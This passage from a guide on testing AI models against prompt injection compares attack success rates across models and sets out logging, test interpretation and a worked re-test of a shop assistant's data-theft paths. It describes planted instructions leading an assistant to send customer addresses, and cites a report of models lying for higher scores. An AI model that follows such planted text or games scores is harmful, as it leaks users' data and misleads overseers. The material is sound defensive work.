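| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

These are strong results against attackers who refine their methods. But even zero breaches in 129 scenarios would leave an upper bound of 2.3% on the breach rate in similar scenarios, if the 129 were a random sample. In the computer test, all the successes against the model alone came from one scenario, where about 15 of 200 attempts (7.5%) succeeded, compared with an average of 0.54% across all scenarios.

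Anthropic built a separate benchmark with the security company Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers. It used 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some.

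Gray Swan has since launched an independent tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the success rate within 15 attacks was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it also works with the companies it evaluates.

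PromptArmor claims that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of office tasks, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% contradicts that claim, unless PromptArmor made it before the tracker appeared. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a figure that OpenAI reported on 7 October. If 97.13% is the share of single attempts that failed, then 2.87% succeeded, which is close to the 3% in the calculation above, so 50 independent attempts would probably include at least one success.

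### Why a supplier's figure does not transfer

A model's resistance to planted instructions varies with the task. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 followed such instructions in 0.45% of coding attempts but 29.7% of browsing attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar rate in coding but only 0.93% in browsing. An operator who chose between the two based on the coding figures could get a browsing assistant that followed planted instructions about 30 times as often as the other model.

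Attack success rates also depend on safeguards. In an earlier test of browser use, Anthropic measured a rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. An operator who builds an application around the same model may not have those safeguards, and so needs to check which ones are running before relying on the 1.4% figure.

The supplier's scenarios also differ from the operator's system. Anthropic didn't test the shop's order lookup or its delivery notes, and an attacker who wants a customer's address can tailor the attack to the shop by writing about a late parcel. The risk can also be lower in the operator's system than in the supplier's tests. The shop's application disables tools after certain passages, so an instruction that the model follows may still do no harm. A supplier's figure can help an operator choose which models to test, but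 only the operator's own tests cover the sources, tools and controls it has combined.

### Logging and monitoring between tests

An unannounced change can arrive the day after a test. To notice it, and to explain any odd behaviour later, the application should log the following for each request:

- the model version and a hash of the tool definitions
- the identifier and label of every passage in the context
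- every tool call, with its inputs and whether the application allowed it
- every request for human approval and the answer

A reviewer can then look for calls that the user's request doesn't explain, destinations the assistant has not used before, and a rise in blocked calls. More corrections to drafts may indicate false information in a source. The application can also run a few snapshots every night, which may reveal that the model has changed even if its version name is the same.

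Dehghantanha proposes several measures that an operator can calculate from such logs. One is an Unsafe Action Rate, which is useful for comparing months. Another is Time-to-Contain, which the operator can measure in a drill by planting a harmless passage and timing how long staff take to find and withdraw it. The logs contain private data, so few people should be able to open them. They may also contain planted text, so the assistant shouldn't read them.

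### Reading a test result

Testers should check for the effect of an attack rather than rely on the model's account of what it did. To test for data theft, they can use invented customer records and a test server, then check whether the server received anything.

| What the log and test server show | Result | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The planted text never reached the model | No result | Correct the test, or insert the text directly |
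| The model read the text and did not act on it | Pass | Count it as a clean run |
| The model made the planted call and the application blocked it | The model failed, but the control worked | Check whether any other path relies on the model alone |
| Data reached the test server | Fail | Disable the tool or withdraw the source until somebody fixes the path |

Testers can easily mistake the top row for a pass. Anthropic avoided this in its browser tests by choosing environments in which the model always saw the attack. For ordinary tasks, a failure is an unfinished or wrong answer. Testers should compare it with the old version's result, because the old version may have failed too.

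A pass shows only that a particular set of attacks on one path never succeeded in a given number of runs with a specific model version, tool list and set of controls. If the runs were independent, the operator can also state an upper bound on the attacks' success rate. A pass does not show that every attack on that path will fail, and the result no longer applies to the system once the model version, tool list or controls change.

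### The shop's new model

The shop's model supplier announces a new version and lets customers keep the old one for three months. The developers test the new version on a copy of the system while staff continue to use the old one.

The model is part of all eight data-theft paths, but the application already blocks three of them. The developers test those three by submitting the forbidden calls directly, and the application refuses each one. For each of the five open paths, they write 60 different planted texts and run each text five times, for 300 runs per path. If all 300 are clean, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 1%. If the five runs of a text always gave the same result, the developers would have only 60 independent runs, and the bound would be about 5%.

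In 300 runs on the path from the mailbox to email, the new model twice sends the address of an invented customer to the test account, which the old model had never done. These two messages show that the attack can work. The difference is too small to show that the new model is worse, but the security lead doesn't need to prove that.

She could block email sending whenever the model has read the mailbox, but the sending function would then have few uses, so she removes it. On the three open paths that use web requests, the model never tries to put customer data in an address, and an employee still has to approve each address.

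The developers confirm that the application now refuses a call to send a message, then run the 40 ordinary tasks. The new model completes 39, and the old one completed 38. In the remaining task, the new model writes a reply in the assistant's window but doesn't save it as a draft. Staff can correct this themselves.

The change note reads "S = 4, T = 2 to 1, paths 8 to 4, Review". It also lists the model version, the planted texts and the number of runs on each path, so the developers can repeat the tests when the supplier releases another version.
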